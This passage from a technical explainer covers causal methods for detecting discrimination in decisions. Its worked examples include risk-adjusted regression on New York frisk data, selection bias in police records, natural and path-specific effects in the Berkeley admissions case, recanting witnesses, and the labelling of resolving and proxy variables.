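If 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, ρ is −0.4 and the second gap is −20 points. Both gaps are correct. Diploma status is a direct cause of promotion, so the block-set rule requires the analyst to hold it fixed, and the resulting gap of zero shows that the company did not consider race in promotions. But that finding is no defence against a complaint about the diploma requirement itself.

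Dropping every suspicious attribute is not a good solution either. A diploma probably predicts performance slightly in many jobs, and zip code may give a lender useful information as well as standing in for race. If the analyst drops such an attribute, its legitimate part becomes an omitted variable. Ayres suggested keeping it but capping its coefficient, so that it could explain only as much of the gap as someone could justify. Jung and colleagues note that any particular cap is hard to defend. How the analyst treats these attributes can decide a lawsuit. According to the Harvard Law Record's *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, excluding the disputed variables from one regression raised the t-statistic for Hispanic ethnicity from 1.54 to 7.62; researchers usually treat values above about 2 as statistically significant.

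### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose *risk-adjusted regression*, a method that lets the purpose of the decision determine how much each attribute counts. It applies where that purpose is clear and measurable, as when a lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. The analyst first uses every available attribute to estimate each person's probability of the relevant outcome, called *risk*, and then compares decisions about people from different groups who have the same estimated risk. An attribute that does not help to predict the outcome has almost no influence on the risk estimate, so it cannot explain away a gap between groups. Finally, the analyst tests how far an unrecorded factor could change the result.

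Comparing people before the decision avoids a flaw in an older method, the outcome test, which covers only people who received a positive decision. Suppose that white loan applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, that Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and that a bank lends to anyone whose chance is at least 90%. Black borrowers will then repay 99% of the time and white borrowers 95%. Under the outcome test, this difference suggests that the bank held Black applicants to a higher standard, although the bank applied the same threshold to everyone.

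Jung and colleagues tried their method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is armed, so the relevant risk is the probability that the person is carrying a weapon. The researchers trained a model on the people frisked in 2008 and 2009, then estimated the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011. They compared the odds of a frisk, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The table gives those odds relative to the odds for white pedestrians.

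| What the analyst holds fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Every recorded attribute | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Holding risk fixed widens this gap because the white pedestrians were more likely to be armed, with an average risk of 2.7% by the model's estimates, against 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. The kitchen-sink regression narrows the gap because it also holds fixed variables such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but are a poor guide to who has a weapon. Officers also complete the form after the stop, so a ticked box may be partly a justification for the frisk. That would make it a consequence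 of the decision, which a block set must not contain.

To check that the two regressions measure different things, Jung and colleagues simulated ten million stops in which race had no direct influence on frisking. They built the simulation so that, at equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. On a sample of 100,000 of these stops, the kitchen-sink regression correctly estimated almost no direct discrimination, while the risk-adjusted regression gave estimates very close to the true disparities.

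The weakest point is the risk estimate, since nobody knows whether a person who was not frisked had a weapon. If officers frisk people whose answers sound evasive, and the form does not record this, the model will overstate the risk of those they do not frisk. Jung and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor that triples both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of being frisked than white pedestrians of equal risk. A different sensitivity test in the later supplement shows that the result is less secure in some precincts. In those with the highest share of non-white stops, an average error of 0.7 percentage points in the estimated risk might be enough to reverse the gap, though that would be a large error when the average risk is only about 1.7%.

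The original risk model also used race as a predictor, which some people would consider discriminatory in itself. A second analysis in the supplement leaves race out, and the gaps are still large. A more basic limitation is that the method needs an agreed purpose. Finding weapons is a reasonable purpose for a frisk, but a university that wants able, original and varied students has no single outcome to predict.

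### Records that begin with a police stop

The New York figures have another peculiarity. They cover only people whom officers had already stopped, and the lower weapon risk of the Black and Hispanic pedestrians suggests that officers stopped them on weaker evidence. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this kind of selection can make police records misleading about everything that happens after the stop, including the use of force. The graph has the same form as the hidden-ability example:

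race → stop ← behaviour → force

A police stop is a collider. An analyst using police records has to hold it fixed, because the records omit people whom officers saw but did not stop.

In a hypothetical city, officers observe 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians who behave in the same ways. In each group, 200 people do something seriously suspicious and the other 800 do something minor.

| Behaviour | White: stopped | White: force used | Black: stopped | Black: force used |
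|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 200 | 80 | 200 | 100 |
| Minor | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |

The officers stop Black civilians for minor behaviour that they ignore in white civilians. They also use force in 50% of serious cases involving Black civilians but only 40% of those involving white civilians. The extra stops seldom lead to force, so they lower the recorded rate of force for Black civilians to 40% of stops, the same as for white civilians, and conceal the discrimination in the use of force.

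To correct for this, an analyst needs to know what share of the stops of Black civilians would not have happened if the civilians had been white. In this city it is 100 out of 300. If all 300 had been white, officers would not have stopped those 100, and would have used force on 80 of the other 200. Race therefore accounts for 40 of the 120 uses of force, or about 13 per 100 stops, although a simple comparison of the records shows no difference. Analysts cannot calculate this share from real records, so Knox and colleagues took it from separate research on New York stops. They used 0.32 for Black civilians and 0.35 for Hispanic civilians to calculate upper and lower bounds on the effect of race.

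Their best-known comparison is with a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, who had used conventional methods on similar records. Fryer's approach implied that officers pushed Hispanic suspects against a wall because of race in 2.4 of every 1,000 encounters, which was not statistically significant. Knox and colleagues estimated at least 26. They later published an *Erratum* to that sentence and a *Corrigendum* concerning the assumed shares of biased stops, so the exact multiple is less reliable than the general point. Their adjustment for selection also depends heavily on the assumed share of biased stops. If that share were zero, this kind of selection would cause no bias.

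### When records of a second decision are enough

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that selected records can still reveal discrimination in a later decision. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. The officer may have arrested the person because of race. But the prosecutor learns the person's race only afterwards, from the report, and one can imagine changing the word "Black" to "white" at that stage without changing anything about the arrest. The quantity of interest is

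E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

where Y(b) and Y(w) are the charging decisions if the prosecutor believes the person to be Black or white, and M = 1 means that police made an arrest. The expression is the average difference between the two decisions among people who were arrested.

An analyst can estimate the effect of perceived race on charging among arrested people under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call *subset ignorability*. Among arrested people with the same recorded attributes, the race the prosecutor perceives must be independent of the charging decisions the prosecutor would make if they perceived the person as one race or the other. In graph terms, the recorded attributes must block the path opened by selecting on arrest. The condition fails if, for instance, prosecutors also consider witness statements that the analyst lacks, and such statements are more common in white people's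 cases. The analyst also needs arrested people of both races with the same recorded attributes.

The invented city shows the condition's uses and limits. If the records describe behaviour accurately, comparing the serious cases gives the correct ten-point difference in the use of force. The minor cases give no answer because their records include no white civilians to compare. The ten-point figure also excludes the harm done by stopping people who should have been left alone. Gaebler and colleagues ask what would change if race changed after the first decision, whereas the corrected figure of 40 cases also counts force that followed from discriminatory stops.

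In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox and colleagues reply that subset ignorability offers no new way to remove the bias and only supplies assumptions to justify the old comparisons. That is largely true, but the assumptions are much more believable in some settings than others. A prosecutor may work from a written file that the analyst can read in full, whereas a police officer on the street sees much that is never recorded. The officer who decides on force is also often the one who made the stop. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that an officer's impression of race might change between the two decisions, for example when a driver shows a licence, but this must be rare. Their defence therefore works well for charging decisions and rather poorly for force during a stop.

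### Checking a proposed grouping

An analyst can catch most of these errors before comparing any rates:

1. Decide whether the question concerns the direct arrow alone or also the effect of a practice, such as a diploma requirement.
2. Draw the graph with the unrecorded causes in it, and add any earlier decision that determined who appears in the data. Treat that earlier decision as held fixed.
3. Remove from the grouping anything that the decision could have influenced, including reasons that the decision-maker wrote down afterwards.
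4. For each mediator or earlier decision held fixed, look for other causes that it shares with the final decision. Hold those fixed too if the data include them.
5. If one is missing, multiply its plausible difference between the groups by its plausible effect on the decision, and compare the result with the observed gap.
6. If the question concerns a practice, ask of each remaining attribute how well it serves the decision's purpose. Where the purpose is measurable, compare people of equal estimated risk.
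7. Check that every subgroup contains enough people from both groups, and leave the comparison open where it does not.

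## Measuring the influence that travels along a chosen path

A block set isolates the direct arrow by holding other variables fixed, but this cannot isolate an indirect path, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold fixed. Pearl's solution, in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, was to imagine that some arrows carry a new value of the protected attribute while the others still carry the old one.

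### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let A be the protected attribute, M a mediator and Y the decision, where Y = 1 means a positive decision. In the Berkeley case, A is 0 for women and 1 for men, and M is the department. M(0) is the department an applicant would choose as a woman, and M(1) is the one the same applicant would choose as a man. A *nested counterfactual* such as Y(1, M(0)) uses one counterfactual value as an input to another. The table gives the four combinations, with admission rates calculated from the figures for the six largest departments.

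| Expression | Meaning | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(0)) | Committees see a woman, who applies where she would as a woman | 30.3% |
| Y(1, M(0)) | Committees see a man, but the application goes where a woman would send it | 30.3% |
| Y(0, M(1)) | Committees see a woman, but the application goes where a man would send it | 51.5% |
| Y(1, M(1)) | Committees see a man, who applies where he would as a man | 44.5% |

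Pearl defines three effects of changing A from 0 to 1, where E is the average over all applicants:

total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

At Berkeley the total effect is 14.2 points. The earlier figure of 15 came from rounded rates. The natural direct effect is zero because women's overall admission rate would have stayed the same if the committees had treated their applications as men's. The natural indirect effect is 21.2 points, which is how much women's admission rate would have risen if they had applied to departments in the same proportions as men and the committees had still treated them as women. This is not a forecast, because department A could hardly have kept admitting 82% of women if hundreds more had applied.

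The word "natural" distinguishes these effects from a *controlled* direct effect, for which the analyst gives everyone the same value of the mediator. If the three-arrow graph is right, the gap in each Berkeley department is a controlled direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, for the reason given at the start of this section.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 21 points, but the total effect is 14. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change means treating men's applications as women's, which would raise men's admission rate by 7.0 points, from 44.5% to 51.5%, so the total effect is 21.2 − 7.0 = 14.2 points. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) avoids the mismatch by measuring the indirect effect with A already changed, as E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]. This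 makes the indirect effect at Berkeley 14.2 points, and the direct and indirect effects then add up exactly to the total. Both definitions are in use, so an analyst who reports an indirect effect has to state which one it is.

### Effects as averages of within-group gaps

To work out the second row of the table, the analyst combines men's admission rates with women's choices of department:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ Pr(admitted | men, m) × Pr(m | women), summed over all departments m

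Subtracting women's actual admission rate gives

natural direct effect = Σ [Pr(admitted | men, m) − Pr(admitted | women, m)] × Pr(m | women)

The natural direct effect is thus an average of the gaps within departments, weighted according to the reference group. The average of the six Berkeley gaps is zero with women's weights. It is −4 points with the weights of all applicants, which Freedman and colleagues used, and −7 points with men's weights, because so many men applied to department A. Women's weights are the natural choice for a complaint brought by women, because they reflect where the complainants applied.

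The formula needs an assumption that no experiment can test directly. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) calls Y(1, M(0)) a *cross-world* quantity because it combines a decision from one imagined world with a mediator from another. Pearl notes that observing it would mean testing the same person twice. The assumption is that the department an applicant would choose as a woman is unrelated to how any given department would judge the same applicant as a man. Hidden ability would break this assumption if it affected both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

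### Following one path through an admissions graph

With several mediators, the analyst can select any set of paths. A *path-specific effect* is the change in the decision when all arrows on the selected paths carry the values that result from changing the protected attribute, and all other arrows carry their original values.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate this with a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score:

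race → opportunity → test score → decision

race → opportunity → preparation → test score → decision

race → decision

"Opportunity" means the education available to an applicant before college, and "preparation" means how ready the applicant is for college. A committee might accept that race affects admission through preparation, but object if test scores also reflect access to coaching. It would then want to measure only the path through preparation.

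Suppose preparation equals opportunity plus 3, and the test score is 20 × opportunity + 100 × preparation + 300. One applicant has an opportunity level of 4 and would have had 6 as a member of the other racial group. The college admits members of the applicant's own group who score at least 1,100.

| Variable | Actual value | Value when the change follows the first path only |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 4 | 6 |
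| Preparation | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Test score | 80 + 700 + 300 = 1,080 | 120 + 700 + 300 = 1,120 |
| Decision | Rejected | Admitted |

The arrow from opportunity to the test score carries the new value, 6, but the arrow from opportunity to preparation carries the old value, 4, because it is not on the selected path. The direct arrow from race to the decision also keeps its old value, so the college still applies the cut-off for the applicant's own group. If the change had also passed through preparation, the score would have been 1,320. The selected path therefore accounts for 40 of the 240 points, which is enough to change this applicant's result. Averaging such changes over all applicants gives the path-specific effect for the population. Nilforoshan and colleagues define *path-specific fairness* as an average change of zero within each group of applicants the analyst chooses to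 examine.

### Direct and indirect discrimination as two effects

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, applied this idea to the redlining problem that their block-set method could not handle. They define direct discrimination as the effect along the single arrow from the protected attribute to the decision, and indirect discrimination as the effect along all causal paths through an attribute whose use the analyst considers unjustified. In their loan example, that attribute is zip code. They treat the effect of race through income alone as explained, so it counts as neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

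The direct effect is the expected change in Black applicants' approval rate if the bank believed they were white. The indirect effect is the expected change if Black applicants had zip codes distributed like those of white applicants. Zhang and colleagues report discrimination if either effect exceeds the threshold τ, and they check the change in both directions.

Suppose a lender ignores race and approves 40% of applicants from redlined districts and 80% from other districts. If 70% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants live in redlined districts, and incomes do not differ, the lender approves 52% of Black applicants and 68% of white applicants. This lender would pass the block-set test. The two-effect test also gives a direct effect of zero, but it gives an indirect effect of 16 points.

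The two-effect test can miss gaps that the certifying algorithm checks one by one, because its direct effect is the natural direct effect, which averages them. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel, so the invented university that favoured men among low scorers and women among high scorers would pass, with a direct effect of about −0.2 points.

Even a zero gap in every subgroup would not show that sex made no difference to anyone, because a committee might reject some women it would have admitted as men and some men it would have admitted as women. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, study the share of people whom each path harms. In one of their examples, the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path harms the other half, yet the total effect harms nobody, because the other path makes up for each person's loss. Since nobody receives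 both decisions, the share harmed is unknown even when the average effect is known, but the admission rates put limits on it. At Berkeley, department C admitted 37% of men and 34% of women. If the three-arrow graph is right, between 3% and 37% of the women who applied there were rejected but would have been admitted as men. Averaged over the six departments, the range is about 2% to 27%. The lower figure comes from gaps of three and four points in two departments, which could be due to chance.

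### Counterfactual fairness

Some analysts forbid every causal path from the protected attribute to the decision. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed this standard in 2017 under the name *counterfactual fairness*. In the version that Nilforoshan and colleagues use, it requires

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

where D is the actual decision, D(a′) is the decision if the person's protected attribute had been a′, and X is everything the decision-maker observed about the person. In path terms, the analyst selects all the paths at once.

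In the formula, the observed attributes X serve as evidence about what the person is like, and those that depend on race change when race is changed. An applicant's test score, for example, helps to show how able the applicant is, but the imagined score under a different race may be higher or lower. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) introduces the idea behind the formula as changing race "while holding all the other attributes unchanged", but that describes a direct effect.

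Counterfactual fairness also does not restrict associations that the protected attribute does not cause. In one graph that Rho and colleagues discuss, a defendant's birthplace affects both race and a risk score. The path from race back through birthplace to the score is not a causal path from race, so the score can be counterfactually fair and still differ between racial groups.

### Four paths in a linear example

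In a linear model, path-specific effects reduce to multiplication. Let A be the protected attribute, M education, R a rating of the applicant's postcode and Y a credit score, and suppose that

M = 0.5A + U₁

R = 0.4A + 0.5M + U₂

Y = 0.1A + 0.6M + 0.3R + U₃

where the U terms are independent of one another and of A. Education affects the postcode because better-educated people can afford to live in more expensive areas. The effect along each path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows.

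| Path | Calculation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| A → M → Y | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.300 |
| A → R → Y | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.120 |
| A → M → R → Y | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.075 |
| All paths | | 0.595 |

The effects add up exactly to the total, and they are the same whichever group serves as the reference. Counterfactual fairness requires only that the total, here 0.595, be zero, even if individual paths still have effects. If the direct coefficient were −0.495 instead of 0.1, the total would be zero and the score would be counterfactually fair, even though the lender lowered people's scores because of A.

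An analyst who accepts education but objects to the use of postcodes has to decide whether to allow the last path, which passes through both. If the objection covers every path through the postcode, the impermissible influence is 0.100 + 0.120 + 0.075, or 0.295. If the analyst accepts every path through education, it is 0.100 + 0.120, or 0.220.

Comparing people who share certain attributes recovers some of these sums but not others. Among people with the same education and postcode, the gap is 0.100, which is the direct effect. Among people with the same education, whatever their postcode, the gap is 0.220, because holding education (M) fixed blocks both paths that pass through it.

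Holding only the postcode fixed does not correctly measure the influence that travels through it. If U₁ and U₂ vary equally, the remaining gap is 0.244, not the 0.400 an analyst might expect from adding the direct effect to the path through education alone. The gap is smaller because the postcode is a collider between A and education, so among people with the same postcode, those with A = 1 tend to have less education than the equation for M predicts. An analyst who subtracted 0.244 from the total would attribute 0.351 to the postcode, when the true figure is 0.195.

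### When one variable must take two values

The table treats A → M → Y and A → M → R → Y as separate effects. To measure the second by itself, the analyst has to let education take its new value where it affects the postcode and its old value where it affects the score directly. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, use a graph with the same four paths. In a version of their notation, the quantity needed is

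Y(0, M(0), R(0, M(1)))

which contains both M(0) and M(1). Records show only one of these for any person.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable W a *recanting witness* if a selected path runs from the protected attribute through W to the decision, and another path from W to the decision is not selected. They use the name because W must respond to one value of the protected attribute along the selected path and a different value along the other, like a witness who changes their story. They prove that when a graph contains a recanting witness, even data from every possible experiment cannot determine the path-specific effect without further assumptions. If there is no recanting witness and no hidden common cause, the data do determine it.

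Their proof uses two imaginary populations, which can be restated in terms of education. Each consists of three equal groups.

| Group | Population 1: education when A changes from 0 to 1 | Population 2: education when A changes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First third | low → high | high → high |
| Second third | high → low | high → low |
| Last third | high → low | low → low |

In both populations, two-thirds of people have high education when A = 0 and one-third when A = 1, so no survey or experiment can distinguish the populations. Suppose people live in a good area exactly when they have high education. A lender approves everyone who has high education or lives in a good area, and half of everyone else. When A = 0, the lender approves 83% of people in both populations.

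Suppose the change in A reaches the lender only through education's influence on the postcode. In population 1, everyone in the first third moves to a good area, and everyone else still has high education, so the approval rate rises to 100%. In population 2, the second third moves to a poor area but still has high education, so the approval rate stays at 83%. The effect along A → M → R → Y is therefore 17 points in population 1 and zero in population 2, although all the evidence about the two populations is identical.

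The admissions example has the same problem. Opportunity was 6 where it affected the test score and 4 where it affected preparation, so it is a recanting witness. The calculation was possible only because the example supplied an equation for each variable and both opportunity levels for the same person, neither of which a real college would have.

Some effects can still be measured when a graph contains a recanting witness. For a graph with these four paths, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* that the data determine the direct effect and the combined effect of the two paths through education. If the analyst has recorded education, the effect along A → R → Y can be measured too, as *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) also shows. Only the division of education's influence between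 its two paths cannot be measured.

In the linear example, the data determine even that division. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception, and Le and colleagues' formulas show why. If education and postcode each add a separate amount to the score, the analyst needs only the average of M(0) and the average of M(1), without knowing which values belong to the same person. The analyst can check this condition by testing whether the effect of the postcode depends on education. The effects are also measurable if A changes everyone's education by the same amount, as it does in the example, because the analyst can then calculate M(1) from M(0). This second condition is much harder to defend, since no data can confirm it. A yes-or-no decision with a cut-off will usually break the first condition, because a good postcode makes no difference to someone whose education is already enough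 for approval.

Hidden common causes create further difficulties. In *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012), Ilya Shpitser extends the rule from single variables to "districts", groups of variables connected by hidden causes. A district can recant even if no single variable in it does.

### Backward closure

The analyst can avoid recanting witnesses through the choice of permitted variables. In this approach, the analyst accepts any path that contains at least one variable from a permitted set B. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives a sufficient condition as part of a method for removing chosen effects from profiles that language models write. No recanting witness arises if B is *backward closed*, meaning that for every variable in B, each direct cause that the protected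 attribute influences is also in B.

In the four-path example, the set {education} is backward closed, because A is the only cause of education in the graph. With this set, the permitted influence is 0.375 and the rest is 0.220. The set {postcode} is not backward closed, because education affects the postcode and depends on A. Permitting only the postcode would permit A → M → R → Y but forbid A → M → Y, which makes education a recanting witness. Adding education to the set solves this but leaves only the direct arrow forbidden.

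The condition works because it sorts paths by their first arrow. On any accepted path, the first variable in B, the permitted set, must come directly after the protected attribute. If another mediator came just before it, backward closure would require that mediator to be in B too, and the variable would not be the first. Paths that share a first arrow are therefore all accepted or all rejected, and no variable has to take two values. This agrees with Avin and colleagues' result that every measurable path-specific effect is equivalent to one in which the analyst switches off only arrows that leave the protected attribute.

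Backward closure makes the effect measurable but restricts the judgements an analyst can express. Once education is in B, the analyst has also accepted its influence through the postcode, a path that an opponent of redlining might well reject. The admissions committee that accepts preparation but objects to coaching cannot meet the condition either. Because opportunity affects preparation, the committee would have to permit opportunity too, along with the path it objects to. Okanović and colleagues note that the data may still determine the effects without backward closure if the analyst makes stronger assumptions, such as those of the linear example.

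### Bounds and substitutes

Data that cannot determine an effect may still narrow its possible range. In the longer version of their work, Zhang and colleagues calculate limits by replacing the witness's unknown second value with the most and least favourable possibilities. In the two imaginary populations, one-third of people have low education when A = 0, and the analyst does not know where they would live after the change. The lender would approve 100% of the population if they all moved to good areas and 83% if none did. The effect therefore lies between zero and 17 points, and the two populations show that it can reach either limit. With a five-point threshold, the analyst cannot say whether there is indirect discrimination.

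Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the Adult census data. They asked how much women's chances of a high income would change if their sex were switched to male only along the paths through one chosen attribute. For each of the five attributes in the table, marital status or another variable is a recanting witness. A positive figure means those paths put women at a disadvantage.

| Attribute on the selected paths | Lower limit (points) | Upper limit (points) |
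|---|---|---|
| Education | −11.4 | +36.1 |
| Weekly hours | −2.7 | +7.2 |
| Occupation | −6.9 | +3.9 |
| Type of employer | −1.4 | +1.6 |
| Relationship | −8.6 | +1.5 |

If the graph is right, the limits rule out a disadvantage of more than five points through occupation, type of employer or relationship. They don't show whether there is one that large through weekly hours, and they are almost useless for education, where the range is over 47 points wide. The limits may be wider than necessary because the calculation ignores how common each of the witness's new values is.

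Rho and colleagues use a more general method that works for any counterfactual measure, as long as the recorded variables have a limited number of values. Their algorithm first finds the graphs that could have produced the data, and the analyst discards those that contradict what is known about the case. The algorithm then samples many complete models that fit the data and the remaining graphs, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range. This range reflects uncertainty about both the graph and the hidden causes, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume a single graph is correct when calculating their limits.

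Another option is to measure a slightly different quantity, the *recanting-twin* effects that Iván Díaz introduced in 2023 and Le and colleagues examine. These effects replace one of the witness's two values with the value for a randomly chosen person who has the same background characteristics. The data determine these effects, and they are zero whenever the path affects nobody's outcome. They also have the same sign as the true effect if the path moves everyone's outcome in the same direction.

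Without that condition, the substitute can mislead. In the two imaginary populations, the education value that directly affects the lender would come from a random twin. Before the change, a person and an unrelated twin both have low education one time in nine, so the approval rate is 94.4%. After the change, both have low education two times in nine, and the rate falls to 88.9%. The recanting-twin effect is −5.6 points in both populations, while the true effect is +17 points in one and zero in the other.

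Le and colleagues ran simulations to measure how often such disagreements occur when a path can help some people and harm others. Across four scenarios with 320 settings in total, the recanting-twin effect had the wrong sign in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths in the wrong order in 15% to 56%. The error rate depended strongly on how closely M(0) and M(1) were related, which the data cannot show. A recanting-twin effect is therefore reasonable evidence that a path is active, but poor evidence of whether that path does more harm than another.

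## Marking variables as legitimate, and what that permits

Before calculating a path-specific effect, an analyst must decide which paths to count, but as mediators are added there are soon too many paths to judge one at a time. The linear example had two mediators and four paths. With ten mediators in a fixed order, each of which may influence all the later ones, there are 1,024 possible paths from the protected attribute to the decision, one for each set of mediators a path might pass through. Kilbertus and colleagues call judging every path "tedious in practice". Most analysts instead label the ten variables and use a rule to classify all 1,024 paths from those labels. The rule needs a default for paths that contain no labeled variable, and this default can matter as much as the labels.

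### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues define a *resolving variable* as one that the protected attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley case, an analyst who accepts gender's influence on department choice would label that choice resolving. A variable exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if it is not resolving and a directed path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. The definition applies to test scores as well as to the decision, so an analyst can screen inputs before anyone builds a rule that uses them. Under this sceptical viewpoint, every path from the protected attribute is suspect unless it contains a resolving variable.

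A *proxy* is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that, in the analyst's view, should not affect the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues mean clearly defined, observable quantities that correlate strongly with the protected attribute, such as a person's name or the languages spoken at home. A decision exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if a directed path runs from the protected attribute to the decision through a proxy. This is the benevolent viewpoint, which accepts every path unless it contains a proxy.

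Taken literally, the benevolent default allows even the direct arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. That does little harm in the automated systems Kilbertus and colleagues use as examples, because those systems receive a name or postcode but never the protected attribute itself. A human committee does see the attribute, so an analyst studying one has to prohibit the direct arrow separately.

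The four-path example illustrates the effect of the defaults. In it, the protected attribute A influences a credit score Y directly, through education M, through a postcode rating R, and through education and then the postcode rating.

| Rule | Barred paths | Impermissible influence |
|---|---|---|
| Education is resolving and everything else is suspect | A → Y, A → R → Y | 0.100 + 0.120 = 0.220 |
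| Postcode is a proxy and everything else is acceptable | A → R → Y, A → M → R → Y | 0.120 + 0.075 = 0.195 |
| Postcode is a proxy and the direct arrow is also barred | A → Y, A → R → Y, A → M → R → Y | 0.100 + 0.120 + 0.075 = 0.295 |

The sceptical and benevolent rules disagree about the path through both education and postcode. The sceptical rule accepts it because education lies on it, and the benevolent rule rejects it because postcode does. An analyst who uses both labels must therefore decide which takes precedence. The choice also affects what can be measured. Outside special cases such as this linear model, data can determine only the influence barred by the first rule, because the other two make education a recanting witness.

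Kilbertus and colleagues avoid that problem with a second definition, which asks what would happen if someone set the proxy P to a chosen value for everybody and left its causes alone. The notation for this is do(P = p). A prediction Ŷ exhibits no *proxy discrimination* if, for all values p and p′,

Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

The question is now whether the postcode affects the score at all, rather than how much of A's influence passes through it. If the graph is right, an analyst who has recorded A and education can answer this question from ordinary data. In the example, each extra point on the postcode rating adds 0.3 to the score, so the score fails the test.

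This definition bars more than the influence of A. People's postcodes also depend on U₂, which stands for everything else that determines where they live, and the lender may not use that part either. But the definition is more lenient than the path-based version when the postcode also influences some other input, because the lender can choose weights that make the two influences cancel. The paths through the proxy still exist, but the proxy has no overall effect, which is why the path-based version has "potential" in its name.

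### Admissible attributes

*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) presents a system for repairing training data. Its users divide all variables, apart from the protected attribute and the decision, into *admissible* and *inadmissible*. An admissible variable plays the same role as a resolving variable. The default is again sceptical, so if a college considers applicants' hobbies, hobbies are inadmissible unless a user marks them as admissible.

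The definition of fairness that goes with these labels relies on imagined interventions. Take a set of variables K and suppose that someone fixes them at the values k for everybody. A decision is *K-fair* if, for every k,

Pr(decision | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = Pr(decision | do(A = 1), do(K = k))

A score is *justifiably fair* if it is K-fair for every set K that contains all the admissible attributes. If education is the only admissible attribute in the credit example, there are two such sets. Fixing education alone leaves a gap of 0.220 between the groups, and fixing education and postcode leaves 0.100, so the score fails both tests.

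The larger set matters because influences can cancel. Suppose the lender changes the direct coefficient from 0.1 to −0.12. With only education fixed, the direct influence offsets the 0.12 that comes through the postcode, and the gap disappears. Fixing the postcode as well reveals the direct influence of −0.12.

Salimi and colleagues prove that a decision is justifiably fair if every directed path from the protected attribute passes through an admissible attribute. The converse requires the data to be *faithful* to the graph, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph's structure. Justifiable fairness therefore agrees with the absence of unresolved discrimination unless influences happen to cancel.

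Two invented colleges show why the definition uses interventions. In College I, department A admits 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, while department B does the reverse. The college admits 32% of each sex overall because four-fifths of each sex apply to the department that disfavours them. Intervening to set applicants' department reveals the discrimination, and so would an ordinary comparison within departments.

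In College II, the ordinary comparison fails because of the same hidden-ability problem. Both departments admit every qualified applicant and no one else, and half the applicants of each sex are qualified. All the men who apply to department A are qualified, so it admits 100% of them, compared with 80% of the women who apply there. Department B admits 44% of men and 20% of women. If someone assigned every applicant to the same department, the admission rate would be 50% for both sexes. An analyst can calculate that figure only if the data include qualifications.

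Salimi and colleagues also offer a test that needs no causal graph. A variable's *Markov boundary* is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest uninformative about it. If the decision's Markov boundary contains only admissible attributes, the decision is justifiably fair.

### Two graphs that produce the same data

A theorem by Kilbertus and colleagues shows that no test for unresolved discrimination works in general without a causal graph. At Berkeley, a possible hidden cause made the verdict undecidable, but the theorem applies even when there are no hidden causes. Even if an analyst knows the exact joint distribution of the protected attribute, the true outcome and all the features, and has already labelled the resolving variables, no criterion based on that distribution alone can generally determine whether the best possible predictor exhibits unresolved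 discrimination.

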